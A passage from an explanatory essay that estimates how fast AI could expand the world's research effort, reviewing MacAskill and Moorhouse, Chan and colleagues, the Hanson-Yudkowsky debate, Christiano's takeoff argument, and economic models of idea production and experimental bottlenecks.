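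Human researchers also repeat each other's work, so the last discount should cover only the extra duplication among copies. That extra duplication might be substantial, since copies of one system have the same training and may tend to try the same ideas. Also allowing for diminishing returns to added researchers when converting effort into progress could subtract the same loss twice.

Quality is the hardest factor to estimate, and it may not work as a multiplier. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this game to show that a gain in ability can matter as much as a vast increase in the number of people. In research, a million mediocre systems might never find what one outstanding researcher would. Systems better than any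 person could also contribute far more than their number suggests.

A second method starts from computing power. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion *tokens* a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives about 20 million researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

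The middle of that range is about twice the number of human researchers, and it counts only one company's computers. But the estimate assumes AI that works at expert level and costs no more to run than today's systems. It also assigns all the computing power to research, leaving none for customers. If only a tenth went to research, the middle estimate would be two million. Current systems are also not experts in everything they would have to do. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If their estimate is roughly right, AI does less research than humans mainly because it lacks the ability, and more chips alone would not be enough for it to catch up.

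A third method is to estimate how long people would have needed to produce what AI produces, but this can badly overstate AI's contribution. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match what it did in one year. Ten million researchers work about 20 billion hours a year, so by this measure AlphaFold alone did fifteen times as much research as humanity. But nobody would have paid for that much laboratory work, because no one was waiting for most of the results. It makes more sense to estimate how many extra researchers would have been as useful as AlphaFold, and that number must be far smaller than the hours imply.

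### Does AI's research effort grow 25-fold a year?

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI's research effort matches humanity's, it would continue to grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends held. Each year, the computing power needed to run an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold, while the computing power available grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let a company that can run 1,000 AI researchers this year run 25,000 equally able ones next year.

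They support the tenfold figure mainly with prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a smaller model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold fall. They also argue that doubling the effective compute used in training roughly halves the cost of running a system of a given ability. Effective compute was growing more than tenfold a year, so by this estimate too, the cost would fall about tenfold a year.

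This second argument is weaker than it looks. In one of the two calculations cited for it, halving the running cost takes a fourfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would make systems only about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, and AI's research effort would grow about eightfold instead of 25-fold.

Chan and colleagues (2026) use figures that make the tenfold estimate look cautious. Depending on the task, the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Better software has halved the computing power needed to train a system to a given level about every 4.5 months. That is a 6.3-fold gain each year, compared with the threefold gain MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold. A fully automated workforce on fixed hardware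 would grow that much in about two years if prices fell 9-fold a year, and in eight months if they fell 900-fold.

But falling prices probably overstate the growth of research effort. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, and the 2.5-fold growth in hardware may already include some of that gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year. Removing that improvement from the tenfold fall in prices lowers the total from 25-fold to about 18-fold. The steepest price falls may also matter little for research if they apply to abilities that most systems already have, while researchers need the newest and most expensive systems. Newer systems may also write many more tokens before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive even when each token is cheaper.

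The hardware figure comes from a count of Nvidia chips, whose combined computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this rate up, partly because the count excludes Google's own chips and older chips that companies reuse. Hardware growth is probably the harder of the two trends to sustain, since it needs more factories and electricity every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power and other inputs to stop the growth of the largest training runs within a decade.

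The 25-fold figure could also be too low. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, may add another threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold. Developers can also use their gains to build smarter systems instead of running more copies, and would presumably do so where it helped research more. At the low end, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a decade in which training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, efficiency would improve 2.5-fold and the amount of hardware for running AI would double, so research effort would grow fivefold.

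They describe the 25-fold rate as 600 times faster than the growth of human research, dividing 2,400% by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about eighty, because AI's research effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every eighteen years.

### From one per cent to parity

If AI's research effort starts at a share s of human effort and grows by a factor g each year, it matches human effort after ln(1/s) / ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from 1%, this takes 1.4 years at 25-fold growth and 2.9 years at fivefold growth. If human effort also grows by 4% a year, it takes less than a month longer in either case.

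| AI's share of human effort at the start | Years to parity at 5-fold growth | 8-fold | 25-fold | 75-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

When growth is this fast, the date of parity depends much more on the growth rate than on the human count. Using 97 million people as the baseline instead of 7.8 million would make the target twelve times as large, but it would delay parity by only about nine months at 25-fold annual growth and nineteen months at fivefold.

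Parity would also arrive with little warning in the statistics. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, then one year before parity it would add 4% to human research effort, about as much as the usual yearly increase in researchers. One year after parity, AI would do 25 times as much research as all people together.

Nobody has measured AI's present share of research, and 1% is an illustration. It corresponds to the 100,000 expert-level AI researchers at the start of one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples. The formula also assumes that effort rises smoothly, which may be wrong if AI is limited by its abilities. A company might have enough computing power for millions of AI researchers and still get little independent research because the systems cannot finish long projects. Once they could, AI might go from a small share to matching human research within months. If they never learned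 to choose good problems or recover from their mistakes, cheaper copies would not bring AI any closer to matching it.

The length of the projects that AI can complete may therefore be a better guide to the date of parity than the number of AI copies. In 2023 the best systems could handle research tasks that take an expert seconds, and the best systems now complete some that take hours to days. Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Parity across all of science would require more, because skill at AI research may not carry over to fields such as biology, where answers are harder to check.

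### A fast laboratory can still be small

The speed-ups that AI companies report concern a tiny part of world research. Suppose a field employs 100,000 of the world's 10 million researchers, or 1%, and AI makes it ten times as productive. The field now does the work of a million researchers, so world research rises from the equivalent of 10 million researchers to 10.9 million, or 9%. To double world research by itself, the field would have to become about a hundred times as productive.

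A single AI company does an even smaller share of the world's research. The leading developers employ thousands of researchers each. If one with 5,000 became ten times as productive, it would add the equivalent of 45,000 researchers, less than half a per cent of the world's research workforce. At 4% growth a year, that workforce adds as many people in about six weeks.

This arithmetic leaves out the effect of the company's results on other fields. A better battery mostly helps people who use batteries, but a better AI system may help researchers in almost any field. Suppose an AI company halves the cost of running its systems and makes the cheaper version available to all researchers. AI's research effort then doubles. If that effort was 1% of human effort before, total research rises by about 1%. If it already equaled human effort, total research rises by half. AI research therefore matters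 more to the rest of science as AI does more of that science, as long as the new systems are good at more than AI research and people outside the company can use them.

### Could one system outrun everyone else?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, explosive rise in one system's abilities.

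Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might go from unimpressive to more capable than everyone else in weeks or even hours. He argued that people had always improved their tools and institutions with brains that stayed much the same, whereas an AI that rewrote its own design would become better at making further improvements. He also pointed to human evolution, since a human brain is a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, yet people have reached the moon. A few of the right changes to an AI's design might likewise make an enormous difference, and its owner could benefit without trading with anyone.

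Hanson thought that machines able to replace people might make the world economy double in months or even weeks, compared with about fifteen years at the time, but he doubted that one project would capture the gains. In his view, most progress comes from many small improvements spread across many people and firms, and even a very clever project would fall behind if it had to make them all itself. Farming and industry both raised the rate of growth sharply without letting one village or one firm outgrow the rest of the world, because others copied the new methods or traded for their products. In response to the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that people owe much of their power to culture, which lets them pass on and combine what others have learned.

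Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much of intelligence comes from a few general principles and how much from accumulated knowledge. Later AI gives each of them some support. Similar training methods now produce systems that write programs, translate and answer chemistry questions, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general principles better than the idea of separate tools for separate tasks. But those systems learned from an enormous amount of text written by millions of people, and training them requires costly computing equipment. This looks more like Hanson's accumulated knowledge than a lone program redesigning itself.

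Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between these two in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expected rapid growth but thought that weaker AI would transform the economy before any system became powerful enough to outpace everyone else. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money, and many firms will be competing to improve it. His test of this view was whether world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate.

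Christiano did not think the chimpanzee example showed that AI would improve abruptly. Evolution had not selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, so a large gain in that ability could appear as a by-product when evolution began to favour related ones. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step, so they should get such gains earlier. Yudkowsky replied that some abilities may still appear abruptly, and that regulation and slow adoption could keep earlier systems from visibly affecting world output. The second point weakens Christiano's test more than his argument, since AI could improve gradually without a visible effect on the economy.

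The growth rates above help show what a runaway lead would require. Suppose four companies' AI workforces follow the same path, growing 25-fold a year, but one company is four months ahead. Its research effort is then about 2.9 times that of each rival, slightly less than the other three combined. If all four instead start level, but one grows 25-fold a year and the others fivefold, the faster-growing company passes the others' combined effort in about eight months. To outrun everyone, a company therefore needs a faster growth rate that its rivals cannot copy, not just an early start.

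Copying has been quick so far. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download and run trail the best closed models by four months. That supports Hanson and Christiano's view for now. But the comparison may miss systems that companies use internally before release, and a company that had found a much faster way to improve its AI would have good reason not to release it.

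## How much research effort a given speed-up of technology takes

At parity, AI would double the world's research effort, but technology would probably not progress twice as fast. Some of the added researchers would repeat each other's work, and faster progress would use up the easy discoveries sooner. Economists usually describe both effects with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses it to calculate how much research effort would produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and the same method gives the effort needed for smaller speed-ups.

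### The equation for new ideas

The equation relates the growth rate of technology to research effort, S, and to the level of technology already reached, A:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The constant α (alpha) only sets the scale, so that today's effort and technology give today's growth rate. The results below depend on λ (lambda) and β (beta).

λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort, which was 0.6 in the battery field. It is below 1 if people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, an effect that economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75. A hundred times the effort for a year then gives only about 30 times the progress, and the doubled effort at parity gives about 1.7 times the progress (2 to the power 0.75).

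β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. Economists call this "fishing out", because researchers tend to catch the easy ideas first. With the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, 2.4, the same effort improves a technology only about a fifth as fast once it has become twice as good. To keep the old rate, the field would need about nine times as much effort.

Economists first applied the equation to the whole economy and later to particular technologies such as computer hardware, crops and medicines, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For the whole economy, A is usually *total factor productivity*, a country's output per combined unit of labour and capital. This is a rough measure of technology, because a new drug that saves lives without raising output hardly affects it, and a better-run warehouse can raise it without any invention.

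The equation implies that if an AI company with 5,000 researchers became ten times as productive, technology as a whole would progress only about 0.3% faster, not counting what other researchers could do with the company's products. If AI added 10% to all human research effort, technology would progress about 7% faster.

### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

In an earlier, influential model by the economist Paul Romer, β is zero. A constant number of researchers then keeps technology growing at a constant rate, and ten times as many make it grow up to ten times as fast. American research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, measured as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated men. Under Romer's model, that increase should have accelerated growth enormously, but productivity growth has stayed flat or declined.

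In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied individual industries, products and firms, and in case after case found the same pattern of rising research effort and falling output per researcher. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. The industry kept up this pace only by hiring more researchers, and each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many as it did in the early 1970s.

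For the American economy between 1930 and 2015, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. It is hard to tell from the data which case is right, because when effort and technology both grow steadily for decades, a shortfall in progress could come from duplicated work or from the remaining ideas being harder. The historical data mainly pin down the ratio of β to λ, which is a little over 3 in both cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt the assumption that λ is 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, and they mention other work with some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

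β also depends heavily on the measure of technology. If the density of chips doubled every two years for forty years, it rose about a millionfold while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. With λ at 1, this gives a β of about 0.2, far below the 3.1 for the whole economy. But the number of chip researchers still had to grow by 7 or 8% a year, faster than research as a whole, to keep the pace constant. A low β therefore does not mean that a field is easy to accelerate beyond its usual pace.

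Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the usual reading of these trends and suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, researchers may be discovering about as much as ever, but less of it reaches the market, so productivity figures understate what they find. A large rise in research effort would then produce more ideas than the equation predicts, but it would not necessarily raise incomes more than predicted, because the ideas would still be hard to sell.

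### How growing effort keeps progress steady

The equation can explain why a growing number of researchers has produced roughly constant growth. Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year. With λ at 0.75, this alone would raise the growth rate of technology by about 3% each year, for example from 1% to 1.03%. But each 1% improvement in technology lowers the growth rate by 2.4%. The two effects cancel when technology improves by 1.25% a year, because 2.4 × 1.25 is 3.

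Economists call this balance a *steady state*. In general, the steady growth rate of technology is λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β:

0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

If technology grew faster than 1.25%, ideas would become harder to find more quickly than new researchers could make up for, and growth would slow towards that rate. If it grew more slowly, growth would pick up. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

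In the long run, the pace of progress depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. If the world had ten times as many researchers at every future date as it otherwise would, technology would improve faster at first, but its growth rate would eventually return to 1.25% a year. Technology would end up about 59 years ahead of schedule, which is how long effort takes to rise tenfold at 4% a year.

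By the same reasoning, if research effort without AI grew only as fast as the world's population does now, about 1% a year, technology would eventually improve by only 0.3% a year. Part of AI's contribution might therefore only prevent a slowdown.

### What a century in a decade would take

For technology to progress at ten times its usual rate, research effort must first rise enough to reach that rate, and then keep growing to maintain it as new ideas become harder to find.

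With λ at 0.75, the initial rise in effort is 10 to the power 1/0.75, or about 21.5-fold. If effort stayed at that level, progress would soon slow, falling to about 2.5 times the usual rate after ten years. The decade would bring about 46 years' worth of progress instead of a hundred.

To hold the tenfold pace, research effort must also grow ten times as fast as usual, at 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies effort by another 29 over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the two factors to get a total increase of about 620 times. Applying their method to smaller speed-ups gives the other two rows of the table. The last column assumes ten million researchers at the start.

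| Speed of progress, kept up for ten years | Immediate rise in effort | Growth in each later year | Total rise after ten years | Equivalent researchers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the usual rate | 2.5-fold | 8% | 5.4-fold | 54 million |
| 5 times | 8.5-fold | 20% | 53-fold | 530 million |
| 10 times | 21.5-fold | 40% | 620-fold | 6.2 billion |

The required effort rises much faster than the speed-up. Doubling the pace of technology would take the equivalent of 54 million researchers by the end of the decade, which is below the highest estimate of how many people already do some research. A tenfold pace is five times as fast as a doubled one, but it would take the equivalent of 6.2 billion researchers by then, over a hundred times as many. That is about three-quarters of everyone alive, more than any human workforce could supply.

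The 620-fold figure is somewhat too low, even if the equation is right. Growth of 4% a year compounds to 48% over ten years, so fitting ten ordinary years of progress into each calendar year takes annual growth of 48%, not 40%. This correction raises the total to about 1,090-fold. It matters less for smaller speed-ups, raising the figure for a fivefold speed-up from 53 to 61 and for a doubling from 5.4 to 5.5.

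The immediate jump is also a simplification, because AI's research effort would presumably grow over months or years. If effort instead grew at a constant rate from the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it would have to double every year, making it about a thousand times as large by the end of the decade. Their result is close to what the equation gives when calculated in yearly steps. If effort and technology change continuously, effort has to grow by about 120% a year and ends up more than 2,500 times as large. Gradual growth requires a larger total increase than an immediate jump because most of the effort arrives late in the decade, with little time left to use it. The answer is probably best read as somewhere between several hundred and a few thousand times.

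Increases this large would be hard to achieve with human researchers alone, but AI could supply them if its research effort grows as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In the slower of their two main scenarios, AI's effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of all humans. About three months after that point, AI would do 1.5 times as much research as humans. Added to the human effort, this gives the 2.5-fold rise needed to double the pace. A little under two years after matching humans, AI would do 20.5 times as much research as they do, enough for the 21.5-fold rise.

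### Changing λ and β

Because λ is an assumption and β is an estimate that depends on it, the table below varies both. Each figure is the total rise in effort over ten years, calculated as before, with an immediate jump followed by steady growth. The usual rate of progress is 1.25% a year throughout.

| λ | β | 2 times the usual rate | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.6 | 155 | 2,900 |
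| 0.75 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 53 | 620 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 31 | 290 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 22 | 130 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 11 | 250 | 7,700 |

The first three rows keep the ratio of β to λ at 3.2, close to what Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply. Later growth in effort depends only on this ratio, so it is 40% a year in all three rows, and only the initial jump varies. A tenfold pace requires a hundredfold initial jump in effort if λ is 0.5 and a tenfold jump if λ is 1.

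In the last two rows β is half or twice the usual estimate, which changes the later growth in effort instead. To hold a tenfold pace, effort has to grow by only 20% a year if β is 1.2, and by 80% a year if β is 4.8. The usual estimate could be this far off if the past century was not a steady state, for example because American productivity growth has depended on a temporary rise in the share of people who do research.

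The estimates for doubling the pace of progress are fairly close, ranging from about 4 to 11 times as much research effort. For a century of progress in a decade, the largest estimate is almost sixty times the smallest. But even the largest, 7,700-fold, is well within what AI would supply in a decade of fivefold yearly growth. Uncertainty about λ and β therefore matters a good deal for when progress reaches ten times its usual rate, and less for whether it does.

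### Ten million times the effort

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's slower scenario, which they call conservative, fivefold yearly growth multiplies research effort by about ten million in the decade after parity. They put this growth into the equation and find that productivity rises about 50-fold in ten years, an increase that would normally take more than three hundred years.

A calculation in yearly steps reproduces that figure. With continuous change, the equation gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years of progress, but the difference hardly affects the paper's argument. In either case, ideas become much harder to find, but research effort grows fast enough to more than compensate. By the end of the decade, technology would be doubling about every year and a half.

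The scenario has a lot of room for error. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI's growth could be less than half as fast and still bring a century of progress in a decade. This is about right in doublings, since ten million-fold growth is about 23 doublings and the 2,500-fold rise needed on a smooth path is a little over 11. λ could also be much lower than they assume. If the ratio of β to λ stays the same, a ten million-fold rise in effort still brings a century of progress as long as λ is above about 0.27. At that value, ten times the effort makes progress less than twice as fast.

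The weak point is the assumption that λ stays constant however large the effort becomes. The historical evidence covers a roughly 20-fold rise over most of a century, so we can infer little from it about what the ten-thousandth or ten-millionth copy of one research team would add, or about a rise that takes ten years. λ might be 0.75 when a field goes from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers and close to zero when it goes from a billion to two billion, because by then somebody is already pursuing every useful idea and the rest have to wait for results. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested an alternative equation in which added researchers help less and less, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes a century of progress in a decade much less certain.

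Some of the evidence for λ and β is also indirect. Research effort and productivity rose over the same decades as education, trade and the size of markets, so the estimates may partly reflect those changes. Effort also rose slowly, which gave universities time to train people and laboratories time to expand. Nobody knows whether the same elasticities would hold if effort rose 21.5-fold in two years.

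This objection is much weaker against a prediction that the pace of technology will double. Doubling it requires a 5.4-fold rise in research effort, which is well within the historical range, although a rise of that size took about forty years. The prediction is therefore a modest extrapolation. Predicting three centuries of progress in a decade requires trusting the equation hundreds of thousands of times beyond the range in which it has been tested.

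### Would added AI researchers be worse than the first?

The historical record may also make added research look less useful than it would be with AI. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that researchers have become less able on average as their numbers have grown. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were mostly doing it already, the newcomers would tend to be worse at it, and output per researcher would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

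Ekerdt and Wu test this with American survey data on graduates' earnings and jobs. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research earned more than the non-researchers they left behind. This suggests that people near the boundary between research and other work are weaker than typical researchers but stronger than typical graduate non-researchers. From these comparisons and a model of how people choose careers, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall comes from the expansion of college education to many people who would not previously have gone.

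They treat a fall of this kind as temporary because it has to end when the share of people in research stops rising. Separating it from the permanent difficulty of finding ideas makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85 in the equation. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β would fall from 3.1 to about 1.7. With λ at 1, the increase in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade would fall from about 260-fold to about 70-fold.

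AI systems would not have this problem in the same form, because the millionth copy of a system is as capable as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people, and that their own estimates of progress are therefore too low. But Ekerdt and Wu already set λ to 1 in their equation, and they correct only β. They do not measure how often researchers duplicate each other's work, so their results cannot show that copies of an AI, which all have the same training, would avoid such duplication.

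The 49% estimate depends on how well earnings reflect ability. A gifted scientist may accept a lower salary at a university, and a mediocre one may earn a lot at a profitable company. The surveys also begin only in 1992, so the figures for earlier decades depend more on the model. Still, some decline in average ability seems likely whenever a profession triples its share of the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu cite Danish research which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 reform increased their number.

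## What faster thinking does not speed up: experiments, equipment and computing power

The calculations so far assume that enough thinking can replace every other input to research, such as ten weeks of charging and discharging a battery, the patients in a drug trial or the chips an AI company uses to test a new design. If it can't, a thousandfold rise in AI's thinking may amount to a far smaller rise in research effort.

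*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that more thinking becomes less useful when physical work doesn't keep pace. It therefore raises its estimate of how much research effort must grow to achieve a century of progress in a decade, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Whether that increase is large enough depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### A hundred times the thinking, the same experiments

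Two inputs are *complements* if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like left and right shoes. They are *substitutes* if a project can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Economists often describe the cases in between with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which Kwa used for coding. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimental work, each equal to 1 today, and let w be the share of research spending that goes on thinking. Research effort is then

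(w × T^ρ + (1 − w) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes T^w × E^(1 − w). Labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in the United States, so w is roughly 0.7 if we count all of that labour as thinking.

Suppose AI gives the battery field a hundred times as much thinking, but the field still has the same number of test cells. The table shows the effect on research effort and, if λ is 0.75 as before, on the initial rate of progress. The last column shows research effort with ten thousand times as much thinking.

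| Substitution | σ | Effort, 100× thinking | Rate of progress, 100× thinking | Effort, 10,000× thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 53 times | 20 times | 4,900 times |
| Middling | 1 | 25 times | 11 times | 630 times |
| Weak | 0.5 | 3.3 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |

With weak substitution, effort is 1 / (0.7/100 + 0.3), or about 3.3. More thinking shrinks the first term but doesn't change the 0.3 for experiments, so effort can't rise more than 3.33-fold. Progress could then run at most about 2.5 times as fast, however many AI researchers the field had, which is enough to double its pace but not to fit a century of progress into a decade.

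In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the middle case. They find that with physical inputs fixed, the initial rise in thinking must be 3.7 times larger to reach a tenfold pace, and thinking must then grow 43% faster to hold it. Over ten years, the required rise is about 7,400-fold instead of the earlier 620-fold, so their allowance of an extra factor of ten is about right if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no allowance is large enough unless experiments increase too.

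With weak substitution and a hundred times the thinking, the battery field would need about 7.6 times as much experimental work to progress ten times as fast. It could run more experiments or learn more from each one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing, designing and analysing them. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) describe one way to choose experiments, using AI to rank candidate molecules or materials before anyone pays for a test. If a laboratory now tests a hundred materials to find one that works, a ranking that places it among the first thirteen would provide the whole 7.6-fold gain. The gain is limited, though, because the laboratory still has to test the material that works.

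Simulation can replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this might work in fields such as materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge it is built on, and researchers often run an experiment because they lack that knowledge.

Laboratories could also do more experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move from desk research to running experiments, perhaps directed by AI scientists, and robots to take over later. Robots could work through the night and run many tests at once, though they couldn't make a battery age or a cell divide any faster.

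### Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks

If AI made thinking almost free, laboratories could spend the money they saved on whatever remained slow. Benjamin Jones (2025) models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He is not the Charles Jones who proposed the equation for new ideas.) He divides research into many complementary tasks, each done by a person or a machine. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

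Suppose machines account for a third of research spending, σ is 0.5, and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Jones finds that progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Progress would be 1.5 times as fast just because the machine tasks no longer hold up the project. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that went on machines to the remaining tasks, which raises spending on them by half and multiplies the speed of progress by 1.5 again. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes and buildings stay as they are, progress becomes only 1.44 times as fast.

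At this value of σ, if a share r of today's spending goes on tasks that stay slow, progress in the model can become at most 1/r² times as fast.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending that stays slow | Upper limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 83% | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 67% | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 |
| All machine tasks and half of human tasks | 33% | 9 |
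| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 18 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks, however capable the machines are. Beyond that point, the more tasks they take over, the less productive they need to be. Jones calculates that machines would have to become about a hundred times as productive if they took over 60% of tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%. He concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than its skill at any of them.

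The last two rows show how much ordinary equipment matters. If microscopes, reactors and buildings make up half of machine spending and don't improve, the limit falls from 225 to 18. Jones's model also leaves out duplicated work, which would lower the limit from 18 to about 9 if λ were 0.75. These limits assume that money can buy more of whatever is slow. Money can hire more laboratory technicians, but it can't provide more time.

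The results depend heavily on σ. Jones bases his value of 0.5 on his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study found that inputs were complements in every field, with a median σ close to 0.5. But it compared combinations of people, not of people and machines, so it provides only indirect evidence about AI.

Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is weaker evidence for a low σ than it seems, because calculation may just have been a small part of economics. Even with σ at 1, making a task with a 1% weight in research a million times faster would speed up research as a whole by only about 15%.

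The model's results vary by field. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Jones expects far larger gains in mathematics than in drug development or particle physics.

### When added researchers have to wait

Phil Trammell's alternative equation describes a different limit. It allows for research that people or machines can do side by side but supposes that they do the most easily divided work first. As their number grows, the work that remains is harder to divide, until most newcomers can only wait for somebody else's results. The growth rate of technology then rises with the logarithm of research effort, S, instead of with a power of it:

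growth rate of technology = c × ln(S)

MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of S so that the elasticity today is 0.75, as in their main equation. This makes ln(S) equal to 4/3 today. Multiplying effort by ten million adds 16.1 to ln(S), bringing it to about 17.5, or 13 times its present value. Productivity growth then rises from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, a little above the 15% that would be ten times the usual rate. In the main equation, the same increase in effort would initially make progress almost 180,000 times as fast.

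The effort needed for a large speed-up changes just as much. Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.8 times as much effort instead of 2.5 times. Making progress five times as fast takes about 200 times as much effort instead of 8.5 times, and making it ten times as fast takes about 160,000 times as much instead of 21.5 times.

These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A rough calculation shows its effect. If β is 2.4 and effort grows fivefold every year, reaching ten million times its starting level after a decade, Trammell's version gives about 38 years of progress in those ten years, compared with about 280 under the original equation. Nobody has measured which equation better describes research at such levels of effort, but even the more pessimistic one gives a speed-up of almost four times.

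### Can AI companies replace computing power with thought?

AI research needs no test cells or patients, but it still has to wait for computing power. AI companies test ideas by training models, and they have a limited number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments.

More researchers, whether human or AI, might make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu try to measure how far this works. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. During this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes,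 companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee.

Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, is 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing power. This suggests that labor can substitute very easily for computing power, so a shortage of chips would not hold back a large increase in AI researchers for long.

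The result reverses if the relevant input is the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power became cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their research money on experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them. On this measure, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that added researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

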